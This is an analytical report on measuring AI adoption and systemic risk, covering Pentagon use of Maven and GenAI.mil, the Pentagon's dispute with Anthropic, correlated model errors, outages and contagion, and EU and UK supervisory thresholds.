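Maven has far fewer users than GenAI.mil, but some of them do work in which a mistake could kill people. The system combines satellite images, drone video, troop records and supply data, and uses computer vision to pick out objects. Mazol put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran increased demand. The September figure is a little over 3% of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel.

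Not all Maven users work on targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article about the Pentagon's chief AI officer, reports that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. A budget analyst who checks spending in Maven therefore counts as one user, just like an officer who uses it to choose targets. If most of the 50,000 new users work on logistics, the total could double with little change in how the military selects targets.

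The number of accounts may soon rise much faster than use. Since October 1, the Marine Corps has told its units to give authorized personnel their own Maven accounts on the networks they may use. If officials start counting accounts instead of active users, the total will jump as soon as units set up the accounts.

Stanley says that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 340 a day. That is closer to a measure of intensity, but it doesn't show how much of the work AI did. Maven might have found targets that analysts had missed, or only displayed ones they had already chosen. A more useful record would show how many targets AI suggested first, how many of those suggestions people rejected, and how long they spent checking each one.

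### Weapons with autonomous functions

No comparable count exists for weapons, and any count would depend heavily on the definition used. Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. Some fairly old weapons fit this definition, such as the Phalanx gun, which has been on US Navy ships since 1980 and can automatically detect, track and fire at incoming missiles. A survey of warships in the 1980s could therefore have found widespread autonomy without any machine learning.

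A modern attack drone may count in a survey of AI but not in a survey of autonomous weapons. If a soldier picks a tank on a screen and image-recognition software then keeps the drone on course, the drone uses machine learning but doesn't select its own target.

The Pentagon also can't get a useful figure by adding its AI users and AI weapons together. With half a million frequent chatbot users, 100,000 Maven users and a few thousand weapons, the total would consist almost entirely of office workers, and it would barely change if the number of weapons that choose their own targets doubled.

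### What range is defensible?

| Kind of use | Best public estimate, September 2026 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, mostly for office work | Roughly half to two thirds of Pentagon personnel have used GenAI.mil, and about one in six use generative AI nearly every day | How many users are contractors, and what work they do |
| Intelligence analysis and targeting | More than 100,000 people use Maven, about 3% of personnel | How many work on targeting, and how often people reject its suggestions |
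| Weapons with autonomous functions | None | The number of weapons and how often they act without a person |
| Companies that supply the military | None | Almost everything, since no industry code covers them |

These ranges apply only to the United States and come from remarks by officials who want AI to spread. Averaging the ranges would not give an adoption rate for defense.

### The ban on Anthropic

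A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic became an unplanned test of how easily the military could replace an AI supplier. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes". On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon sent Anthropic the formal notice in early March, Fortune (2026) reported.

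At the time, Claude was built into Maven and remained a key part of the campaign in Iran, according to Washington Post sources cited by Capital Brief. On March 17, Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use there (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The campaign had begun by early March, so its 38 days of strikes were probably over before the move could begin. The military seems to have fought most or all of the campaign using products from a supplier it had just declared a security risk.

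Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, Scientific American reported. The magazine said that swapping one model for another is fairly simple, but that reworking everything built around the old one is hard.

Some of the delay came from reluctance rather than technical problems. Many Pentagon staff and contractors thought Claude was better than the alternatives, according to a March 19 report carried by the radio station WDEZ. Some were deliberately moving slowly, and others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the two sides to settle.

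On September 10, about six and a half months after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that the transition was 90% complete and said he expected the rest by the end of the month. It isn't clear whether the 90% refers to systems, users or the amount of work. Michael said Maven had switched "months ago". Given Stanley's estimate in March, that switch probably ended between seven and 19 weeks after the ban.

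Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and may have overstated the preference. He admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model". He must have meant mainly classified work, because GenAI.mil was already running on Gemini. GenAI.mil's fast-growing user count therefore did not show that the military depended on Claude elsewhere.

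Companies that supply the military also depended on Claude. Capital Brief reported that ten defense startups were replacing it, and a count of Pentagon users would not include them.

The courts have since split over the ban. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The judge also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring contractors from doing business with the company. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions could shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

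A sudden shutdown like that would be much harder to handle than the ban was. Under the ban, the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it installed and tested the replacements, and choose when to switch each system. If Claude had stopped working overnight, staff would have had to work without it for weeks. Claude kept running, so it is still unknown how well they would have managed.

Using several models reduces the Pentagon's dependence on any one of them, but not its dependence on Palantir. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyze data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). If the military has shut the older systems down, it has fewer to fall back on when Maven fails. The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned, with data and interfaces that belong to the Pentagon, which should make it easier to bring in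 another company. But Palantir's software still connects the data to the people who use it, and could take much longer to replace than a language model. NATO's operations command bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so a flaw in the shared software could affect American and allied headquarters at the same time.

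## Does wider adoption mean more systemic risk?

Wider adoption raises the maximum damage an AI failure could do to a sector. The actual damage depends just as much on how many users share the failed system and how many of them can carry on without it. Adoption rates measure neither, so a sector that uses little AI can be at greater risk than one that uses a lot.

### When the largest supplier fails

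Let $a$ be the share of a sector's activity that relies on AI, $s$ the largest supplier's share of that activity, and $u$ the share of the supplier's users (again by activity) that have no fallback. If the supplier fails, the sector loses this share of its activity:

$$L = a \times s \times u$$

The table applies the formula to two invented sectors.

| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity that relies on AI ($a$) | 80% | 30% |
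| Largest supplier's share ($s$) | 25% | 90% |
| Users without a fallback ($u$) | 20% | 80% |
| Activity lost ($L$) | 4% | 21.6% |

Sector B relies on AI for less than half as much of its work as Sector A does, but loses more than five times as much. Sector A could be a banking system in which lenders use several suppliers and still employ people who can assess a loan. Sector B could be a region where most of the hospitals that use AI bought the same triage software and then cut their night staff.

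Adoption can even double without changing the loss. Suppose 40% of a sector's activity relies on one supplier and nobody has a fallback, so $L$ is 40%. If another 40% then moves to a rival supplier, adoption rises to 80% and the largest supplier's share of that adoption falls from 100% to 50%, but $L$ is still 40%. The sector is still less safe, because either of two companies can now cause a loss of that size.

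The loss also grows the longer the outage lasts. A bank may be able to check suspicious payments by hand for an afternoon but not for a month. The Pentagon probably needed at least seven weeks to move its Maven system off Claude.

Surveys are designed to measure only $a$, and they mostly count any use of AI rather than reliance on it. The UK regulators' figures on supplier relationships in finance come close to measuring $s$. Measuring $u$ is hardest, because an organization may not know whether it can work without AI until it has to.

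### Errors that don't cancel out

An AI system can also do damage while it is running normally, if many users get the same wrong answer from it. Suppose $n$ lenders each estimate how risky a group of borrowers is. Their errors average out to zero over time, each lender's error has variance $v$, and the errors of any two lenders have correlation $r$. The average of the $n$ estimates adds up $n$ variances of $v$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rv$, then divides by $n^2$. Its variance is therefore

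$$v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

If the lenders' errors are independent ($r=0$), 100 lenders reduce the variance to 1% of $v$. If $r$ is 0.3, 100 lenders reduce it only to 30.7% of $v$, about as much as three lenders with independent errors would. Adding more lenders cannot reduce the variance below $rv$, so even 1,000 lenders leave it at 30.07% of $v$.

Correlation makes a sector's mistakes happen together without changing their long-run number. In a group of 100 hospitals, for example, each triage system might have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, which averages one failure a day whether or not the failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a day is affected and its neighbors can take the patients. If all 100 hospitals run the same system and it fails everywhere at once, there are no failures on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day no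 hospital can take another's patients.

More accurate AI can still make a sector's overall errors larger if it makes lenders' errors more correlated. Suppose human loan officers' errors have variance $v=1$ and correlation $r=0.1$ between lenders. For 100 lenders, the variance of the average error is 0.109. If AI with $v=0.3$ and $r=0.6$ replaces the officers, that variance rises to 0.181, even though each lender's own estimates are much more accurate. With $r$ still at 0.6, $v$ would have to fall below about 0.18 for the variance of the average to be lower than with human officers. These numbers are invented, but they show why both $v$ and $r$ must be measured to tell whether AI increases or reduces the sector's overall errors.

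### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

A supervisor might hope to keep $r$ low by having banks or hospitals buy from different AI companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the models really are. They took the answers that hundreds of language models had given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. (Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right.)

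| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on the HuggingFace leaderboard and 2.2 on the Helm leaderboard. On both leaderboards, pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A bank that used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and counting its suppliers would not have revealed the overlap.

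A third experiment comes closer to measuring $r$ than these agreement rates do. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score how well résumés fit job descriptions, then compared the scores with ratings they had made by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, averaging the scores of 20 models would remove only a third of the error variance. The true correlation may be lower, because mistakes in the human ratings would make every model appear to err in the same direction.

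The multiple-choice results have a similar weakness. Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excess agreement depends on how independent models are assumed to behave, and on which models and questions are included. For a critical sector, the natural comparison is with the people whose work AI takes over. Kim and colleagues cite another group's finding that, on creative tasks, language models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did, but this may not hold for work as different as reading medical scans.

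Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a random mix of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been a poor fit, but the result is still worrying for lending or benefits, where people wrongly turned down by one office usually hope another will decide differently.

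In a second version of the simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random mix of models, but they were also more accurate, and the accuracy mattered more. They all date from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. If the pattern has held, the mistakes that remain are now more alike.

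A newer test used forecasts, which can be checked against what later happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for correlated errors in AI forecasts and for signs of them in human forecasts on Metaculus, a site where people estimate the chances of future events. Its subtitle refers to the "limits of bias transmission", which suggests that people don't simply absorb the models' mistakes. If that also holds for doctors and loan officers, it is a reason to keep them involved in decisions.

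Some researchers think the worry about shared algorithms is overdone. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan first formalized that worry in 2021, when they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off. Raghavan has since become more skeptical. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the common objections to using one algorithm throughout a field either fail or aren't decisive. In particular, they doubt that using one algorithm makes people more likely to be rejected by every decision-maker.

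That argument is mainly about whether shared algorithms treat individuals badly, and it may well be right about that. It is less reassuring to a supervisor, because a fair and accurate algorithm that every lender uses can still go down for all of them at once. Using diverse models may also reduce accuracy less than Kim and colleagues' results imply. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites earlier work showing that many tasks have many equally accurate models that give different predictions for individual cases. Where that is true, lenders could use different credit models without losing accuracy.

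### Would AI traders follow the herd?

Financial markets have their own version of correlated errors, called herding. In the classic experiments, people trade one after another. Each gets a private, imperfect clue about what an asset is worth and can see what earlier traders did. Someone who ignores the clue and copies the others is herding, and if enough people do it, prices can move far from what the clues justify.

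In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated such experiments with language models as the traders. The models relied mostly on their private information, more so than people do. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI for investment advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But they could also get the models to herd in situations where herding is profitable by explicitly telling them to maximize profit, as trading firms presumably would.

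The experiments also give each trader a separate clue. In a real market, thousands of investors may ask the same model about the same press release. Their "private" information is then the same, and they can all buy at once without copying each other. In that case $r$ is high because the traders share a source, which an experiment about copying wouldn't detect. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026), a set of research slides, describes herding that AI induces among small investors, so people who use a chatbot may herd even if chatbots trading alone do not.

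Liu, who discussed the Hansen and Lee paper at a conference on financial stability, noted that in theory the effect could go either way, since programs might have fewer human biases or might reflect them. A Federal Reserve speech in November 2025 likewise said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability.

### What happened when ChatGPT went down

Outages provide some of the only direct evidence of how much people rely on AI, because they show what people do without it. Researchers at Singapore Management University compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times, and found that volume fell during outages by roughly 10% of its average level.

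The study by He measured small investors' trading in five-minute intervals. During outages, their trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%, or about four trades out of an average of 65. The result held when He excluded outages shorter than 30 minutes and days with company news or economic announcements. A placebo test showed no significant effect.

The 5.6% drop is an estimate of $L$ for one activity and one supplier. It combines how many investors rely on AI, how many of those use ChatGPT, and how many have no alternative, without requiring a separate measurement of each. An adoption survey of the same investors would have estimated only the first, and probably too high, because some people who use ChatGPT can trade well without it.

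The drop in trading didn't necessarily harm anyone. Some investors may have traded an hour later, and a market can work normally with 6% less volume. Most of the outages available to study were also short, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a week-long outage. Investors can also switch to a rival chatbot more easily than a hospital can replace software built into its patient records.

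To put the 10% in perspective, the university's Professor Lin cited research on power cuts. When 0.5% of US electricity customers lost power, stock turnover fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day. This doesn't mean ChatGPT matters more to the market than electricity, because a ChatGPT outage can affect all its users at once, and a power cut on that scale would close the market.

### Why contagion can have a tipping point

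So far, the losses have been limited to the users of the failed system. In finance they can spread further, because when a bank fails, the banks that lent to it can lose money too. *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) models this process and finds a tipping point that depends on how the banks are connected and how much capital they hold. This is the closest thing here to an empirical systemic-risk threshold.

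An earlier draft, Gai and Kapadia (2008), simulates 1,000 banks. Each has 20% of its assets in loans to other banks, spread evenly among its borrowers, and a capital buffer (assets minus debts) equal to 4% of its assets. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses the whole loan. If one borrower fails, a bank with four borrowers loses 5% of its assets, more than its buffer, and fails too, while a bank with ten borrowers loses 2% and survives.

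Whether trouble spreads depends on a number much like the reproduction number of a disease:

$$R=\frac{1}{z}\sum_{j,k} j\,k\,v_j\,p_{jk}$$

Here $p_{jk}$ is the share of banks that lend to $j$ other banks and borrow from $k$, $v_j$ is the chance that a bank with $j$ borrowers fails when one of them does, and $z$ is the average number of borrowers per bank. $R$ is roughly how many more banks each failing bank brings down in the early stages. The failures die out if $R$ is below 1 and can spread through a large part of the system if it is above 1.

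Extra links between banks can raise or lower $R$. They give failures more ways to spread, but they also make each loan a smaller part of the lender's assets, so fewer banks are vulnerable. As a result, contagion is possible only within a middle range of connectedness. In the simulations, one random failure led to a crisis about 80% of the time when banks had three to four links on average. With more than eight links, it did so at most five times in 1,000, but every bank failed each time.

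A system like that would look safe for years. Gai and Kapadia warn that a system that has survived large shocks may not survive the next one, because a shock of the same size can hit a weaker spot. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013) found that spreading loans evenly across many banks makes the system more stable when shocks are small and few, but once shocks pass a certain size or number, the same links spread the damage further.

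AI affects systemic risk mostly through banks' buffers. If every bank uses a credit model that underestimates the same losses, they all have thinner buffers than they think. A bank with six borrowers loses 3.3% if one of them fails, which a 4% buffer would absorb but a 3% buffer would not. Gai and Kapadia found that the risk of contagion can rise extremely fast once buffers fall to critical levels. Two countries where 60% of banks use AI could easily be on opposite sides of that tipping point if one has thick buffers and varied models and the other has neither.

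The model is a limited guide to AI failures because it describes losses that pass from bank to bank, whereas an outage at a large AI supplier affects all its customers directly. The connections in the model are also loans, and nobody has shown that the share of firms using AI can substitute for them.

### Under 1% of machines, 70% of websites

A software failure can cause wide disruption even when it reaches a small share of computers. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but TechTarget reported that it halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organizations and government agencies.

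*Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices* (Gately, 2024) quotes Microsoft's explanation that CrowdStrike's customers are "enterprises that run many critical services". The 1% figure counts a family laptop the same as a computer that checks in passengers, so, like firm-weighted adoption rates, it gives little weight to the users that mattered most. The update was also identical on every machine that received it, so $r$, the correlation between those machines' errors, was close to 1.

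The PHP flaws of October 2026 had far greater reach. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. On October 21, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10. By the next day, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit them.

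By October 26 there was still no mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Decoy servers had received more than 50,000 attack requests. One researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on a decoy whose setup was unusually favorable to attackers. Experts quoted in Greig (2026), *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, had already said that most published attack methods worked only in ideal lab conditions.

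Attackers had to adapt their code to each kind of target, which took time and limited the number of break-ins. Greig (2026), *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes the most successful known campaign, which began with about 19,000 firewalls reachable from the internet. The attackers narrowed these to 240 that suited their method and broke into 24. Two of those seemed to belong to an organization linked to the US government, so the damage there could be serious. Even so, the damage was far less than the "70% of websites" figure had led people to fear.

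Some of the disruption to customers came from precautions rather than attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks and airlines took services offline even though officials in Japan had seen no successful attack. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

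It may be too early to say. The security firm Trail of Bits has reportedly built an attack that works against ordinary server setups, but hasn't released it. If criminals built the same attack while many servers remained unpatched, a single method would work nearly everywhere, and the number of PHP users would then matter a great deal. The two cases also differ because CrowdStrike broke its customers' machines by accident, whereas an attacker had to exploit the PHP flaws.

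AI systems can resemble either case. When customers reach a model through its maker's servers, the maker can change it for all of them at once, and a bad change would spread much as CrowdStrike's update did. Banks that each run their own adapted copy of an open-weight model are closer to the PHP case. They may share a weakness, but an attacker might have to work out a separate way to exploit it at each bank. An adoption survey would count both groups the same way.

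### Does adoption at least set a ceiling?

Supervisors still have good reason to track adoption, because it limits how large the direct loss can be. Since neither $s$ nor $u$ can be more than 1, $L$ can't be more than $a$. If AI handles 5% of a sector's activity, its failure can't directly stop more than 5%, however few suppliers there are. The same limit applies to correlated errors, because AI can't misjudge cases it doesn't handle. Sector A, with 80% adoption, could therefore lose more than Sector B if its suppliers merged or its staff forgot how to do the work.

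Shared suppliers can bring the loss much closer to that ceiling than the formula suggests. Suppose Sector A has four AI suppliers with 25% each, and the users who have a fallback all plan to switch to one of the other three. When one supplier fails, 4% of the sector's activity has no fallback and another 16% tries to move. If the other suppliers can take on only 6%, the sector loses 14% of its activity. If all four suppliers run on the same cloud company and it fails, none of the fallbacks work and the loss is 80%, twenty times the original estimate. UK financial firms have reason to check where their backups run, because their three largest cloud suppliers account for 79% of the relationships they report.

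The ceiling also fails if the adoption figure leaves out some of the reliance on AI. Hospitals running Epic's sepsis model could have told a survey that they used no AI. The figure can also miss organizations that depend on somebody else who depends on AI. For example, a country might have 200 banks and one clearing company that handles 90% of payments between them. If only the clearing company uses AI, to screen payments, the firm-weighted adoption rate is 1 in 201, or 0.5%. But if the company can't operate without that AI and the supplier fails, 90% of payments between the banks stop, even though none of the banks uses AI.

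Counting by activity instead of by firm would make the ceiling correct in this example, if someone traced each payment through every company that handles it. The value of $a$ would then be 90%. A survey of each bank's own use of AI would miss this, even if all 200 answered correctly. It would also miss effects outside finance, such as a hospital that can't pay its suppliers because the clearing company is down.

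## Which adoption figures already serve as thresholds in law and supervision?

EU law already uses a few round numbers to decide when an AI model, an online service or a technology supplier needs closer supervision. These thresholds are set in computing power, users or customers, and are justified more by size and capability than by past failures. None is an adoption rate for a whole sector. The closest is a financial rule based on whether 10% of firms of one kind depend on the same supplier.

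| Rule | What it counts | Number | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute | Calculations used to train a model | More than $10^{25}$ | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model and report incidents |
| EU AI Act, business users | Registered business users in the EU with access to a model | 10,000 | Presumption of high market impact, one of seven criteria |
| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly EU users of a platform or search engine | 45 million | Yearly risk assessments and audits |
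| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms that depend on a supplier, and their assets | 10% of a category | Direct oversight of the supplier, if it also meets other criteria |
| UK critical third parties regime | No fixed count | None | Resilience duties for suppliers the Treasury designates |

### Ten to the power of 25

The AI Act adds duties for general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". It presumes that a model has them once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is

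$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would take about $1.02\times10^{25}$ operations, just over the line. The legal count also includes later fine-tuning and any computing spent on generating artificial training data.

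*Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, gives the reasoning. Systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities, but the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release. Before then, officials can use training compute as "one of the relevant approximations". The threshold therefore depends on how well compute predicts capability and how well capability predicts risk.

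Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best measure currently available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. But a correlation doesn't show where to set the threshold. If risk rises smoothly with compute, either $10^{24}$ or $10^{26}$ could be defended, depending on how many models the regulator had time to examine.

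A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must evaluate it, report serious incidents and work to reduce its risks, according to the Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces.

The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress requires it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, mainly describes new deadlines and clearer powers for supervisors. The Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at $10^{25}$ and marks no amendment.

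A fixed threshold like this becomes less suitable over time for two reasons. Cheaper chips let more developers cross it, including some whose models are far from the most advanced, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If algorithms halved the compute needed each year, a capability that took $10^{25}$ operations in 2024 would take $2.5\times10^{24}$ in 2026, and the presumption would not apply to a new model with that capability. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend regularly reviewing the threshold for this reason.

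Training compute also doesn't reflect who uses a model. A model that nobody has adopted gets the same presumption as one used in every bank in Europe. Training Epic's original sepsis model took a tiny fraction of $10^{25}$ operations, yet hundreds of hospitals were exposed to its weaknesses. This part of the Act wouldn't cover that model however many hospitals used it, because it wasn't a general-purpose model.

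### Ten thousand business users

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, but it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). These include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of registered end-users. Another criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act as adopted in 2024 presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

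That doesn't automatically make the model a systemic risk, because the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a new assessment after six months, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's website.

Ten thousand is a very low threshold for a popular product. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so if each had one account, about 0.03% of them would be enough to meet the presumption. They wouldn't have to use the model, because the criterion covers any business user to whom it "has been made available". Each business user counts once, as in a firm-weighted adoption rate, so a clearing company that handles 90% of a country's payments would count the same as a hair salon with access to a chatbot.

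Recital 111 mentions that a threshold could take the number of users into account, but it doesn't explain why that number should be 10,000.

### What would a better count of users need?

The Commission's research service published an outside study of this problem. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a particular model. They worry mainly about bias. A slight political slant in a chatbot hardly matters in one conversation but could shift public opinion if millions of people use the same model. They think that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that harm from it is "almost certainly materialising right now".

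They propose that companies offering access to a model report three monthly figures:

- registered users of chat products and other interfaces
- internet addresses of users who haven't registered
- users who call the model through an API

A person would count as a user only after sending more than a set number of requests that month, which would exclude people who tried the model once. The regulator would then add up each model's user figures from all the companies that offer it.

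One API user may be a company whose own app serves many people, so Röttger and colleagues would make the app's owner report too. They expect the resulting double counting to have a negligible effect on the total.

They reject surveys as a source for these figures. People may know they use ChatGPT but rarely know which model or version answers them, and the Act regulates individual models. Downloads and search trends don't work either, because they measure popularity rather than how many people in the EU used a model in a given month.

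Röttger and colleagues also explain that nobody can yet set a good threshold, because regulators don't know how many companies offer access to each model or how many people use it until companies have to report. They therefore suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing the numbers. They expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and suggest that reach might count toward systemic risk only once it affects millions of people.

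That procedure would make the threshold practical but wouldn't connect it to harm. The regulator would choose a number that covers the few most popular models, or 90% of all use, whether or not those models had done any damage.

The definition also leaves out most of what would matter in a critical sector. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who only receive a decision based on AI, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count. If 500 loan officers use a model to assess two million applicants, the model's reach is 500. The study also sets aside the use of models in critical settings such as healthcare and finance, which it treats as a different meaning of reach.

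### Forty-five million monthly users

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, sets a threshold for online platforms and search engines of 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of its population. The Commission can adjust the number if the population changes enough. Once the Commission designates a service that meets the threshold, the owner must assess the service's systemic risks every year, take steps to reduce them, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

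OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 30, 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold. At the end of 2025, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate the service. The decision is difficult partly because a chatbot doesn't clearly fit the Act's definition of a platform as a service that spreads content supplied by its users, and because search is only one of the things ChatGPT does.

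A bank supervisor would learn little from designation. "Systemic risk" in this law covers risks such as illegal content and effects on elections, fundamental rights and public health, but not whether payments or emergency care would stop if the service went down. The count toward the 45 million also leaves out people whose bank or hospital has built ChatGPT's underlying model into its own software.

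A threshold of 10% of the population is easy to defend as a measure of potential audience, because a false story can reach more people on a service with 50 million users than on one with 5 million. But the same argument would also support a threshold of 30 million or 60 million users.

### Ten percent of banks or insurers

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, is about operational failure. It lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. They must consider how a large-scale failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers depend on it for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

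The detailed rules set percentages for some of this. One test is whether at least 10% of the firms in a category, such as banks or insurers, use the supplier for critical or important functions. Another is whether the firms that do so hold at least 10% of the category's assets.

The two tests can produce very different results. If 40 of the 2,000 firms in a category rely on a supplier, and those 40 hold 60% of the category's assets, the supplier reaches only 2% on the first test but is far above the threshold on the second.

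The evidence comes from registers in which every financial firm must list its technology contracts. For critical functions, the registers also cover important subcontractors. They could therefore reveal that a bank uses an AI company only through a cloud provider or another firm's software, which adoption surveys would probably miss.

On November 18, 2025, the authorities published their first list of 19 critical suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and companies such as Bloomberg, IBM and SAP, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is building AI models. The authorities had collected the registers earlier that year, before much of the recent growth in generative AI. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon, the list therefore covers Amazon's cloud business but not Anthropic, which makes the model.

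Designation puts a supplier under a lead overseer, which can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. The overseer can also impose penalty payments on a supplier that doesn't cooperate.

DORA's criteria match the three parts of the loss formula, $L = a\times s\times u$ (reliance on AI, the largest supplier's share and users without a fallback), more closely than the other rules do. But the law applies to technology in general, so the share of firms that use a supplier is a poor guide to how many use its AI. The criteria also set a cut-off at 10% of firms, which doesn't imply that an outage does disproportionately more damage at 11% than at 9%.

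Britain has no equivalent numerical threshold. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Officials consider how many and what kinds of firms use the supplier, and how much essential services depend on it. A designated supplier must test its resilience, plan for disruption and report serious incidents to the regulators.

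The British rules took effect on January 1, 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any companies. The EU published its list about ten months after DORA began to apply. Legal and political differences may explain the British delay, but a fixed percentage probably makes it easier for officials to act. Under the British rules, one official may judge that a company is not critical and another may decide the next year that it is, and the company can dispute either judgment.

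### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in October 2025, proposes a set of figures for supervisors to watch but sets no value for any of them that would trigger action.

| Area | Main indicators |
|---|---|
| Adoption, direct | Lists of AI uses by activity, type of AI and materiality; share of firms using AI, by size and type of use |
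| Adoption, proxy | AI patents, AI-related jobs, spending on technology and research |
| Supplier dependence | Share of AI applications from outside suppliers; number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier; cost and time to switch |
| Market correlation | Number of firms using the same pre-trained model or data; statistical links between AI use and price movements; how independently AI trades or lends |
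| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks on the sector; incidents at firms and their suppliers; uses of AI for defense |
| Model governance | AI's share of firms' models; problems that supervisors find; extent of automated decisions |

Most of the figures for supplier dependence, cyber risk and governance are counts that firms or supervisors could supply. For market correlation, the FSB has only proxies, which give indirect evidence, because it knows of no available measure of how AI models interact and no stress-test results. Counting the firms that use the same model would miss some of the danger, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

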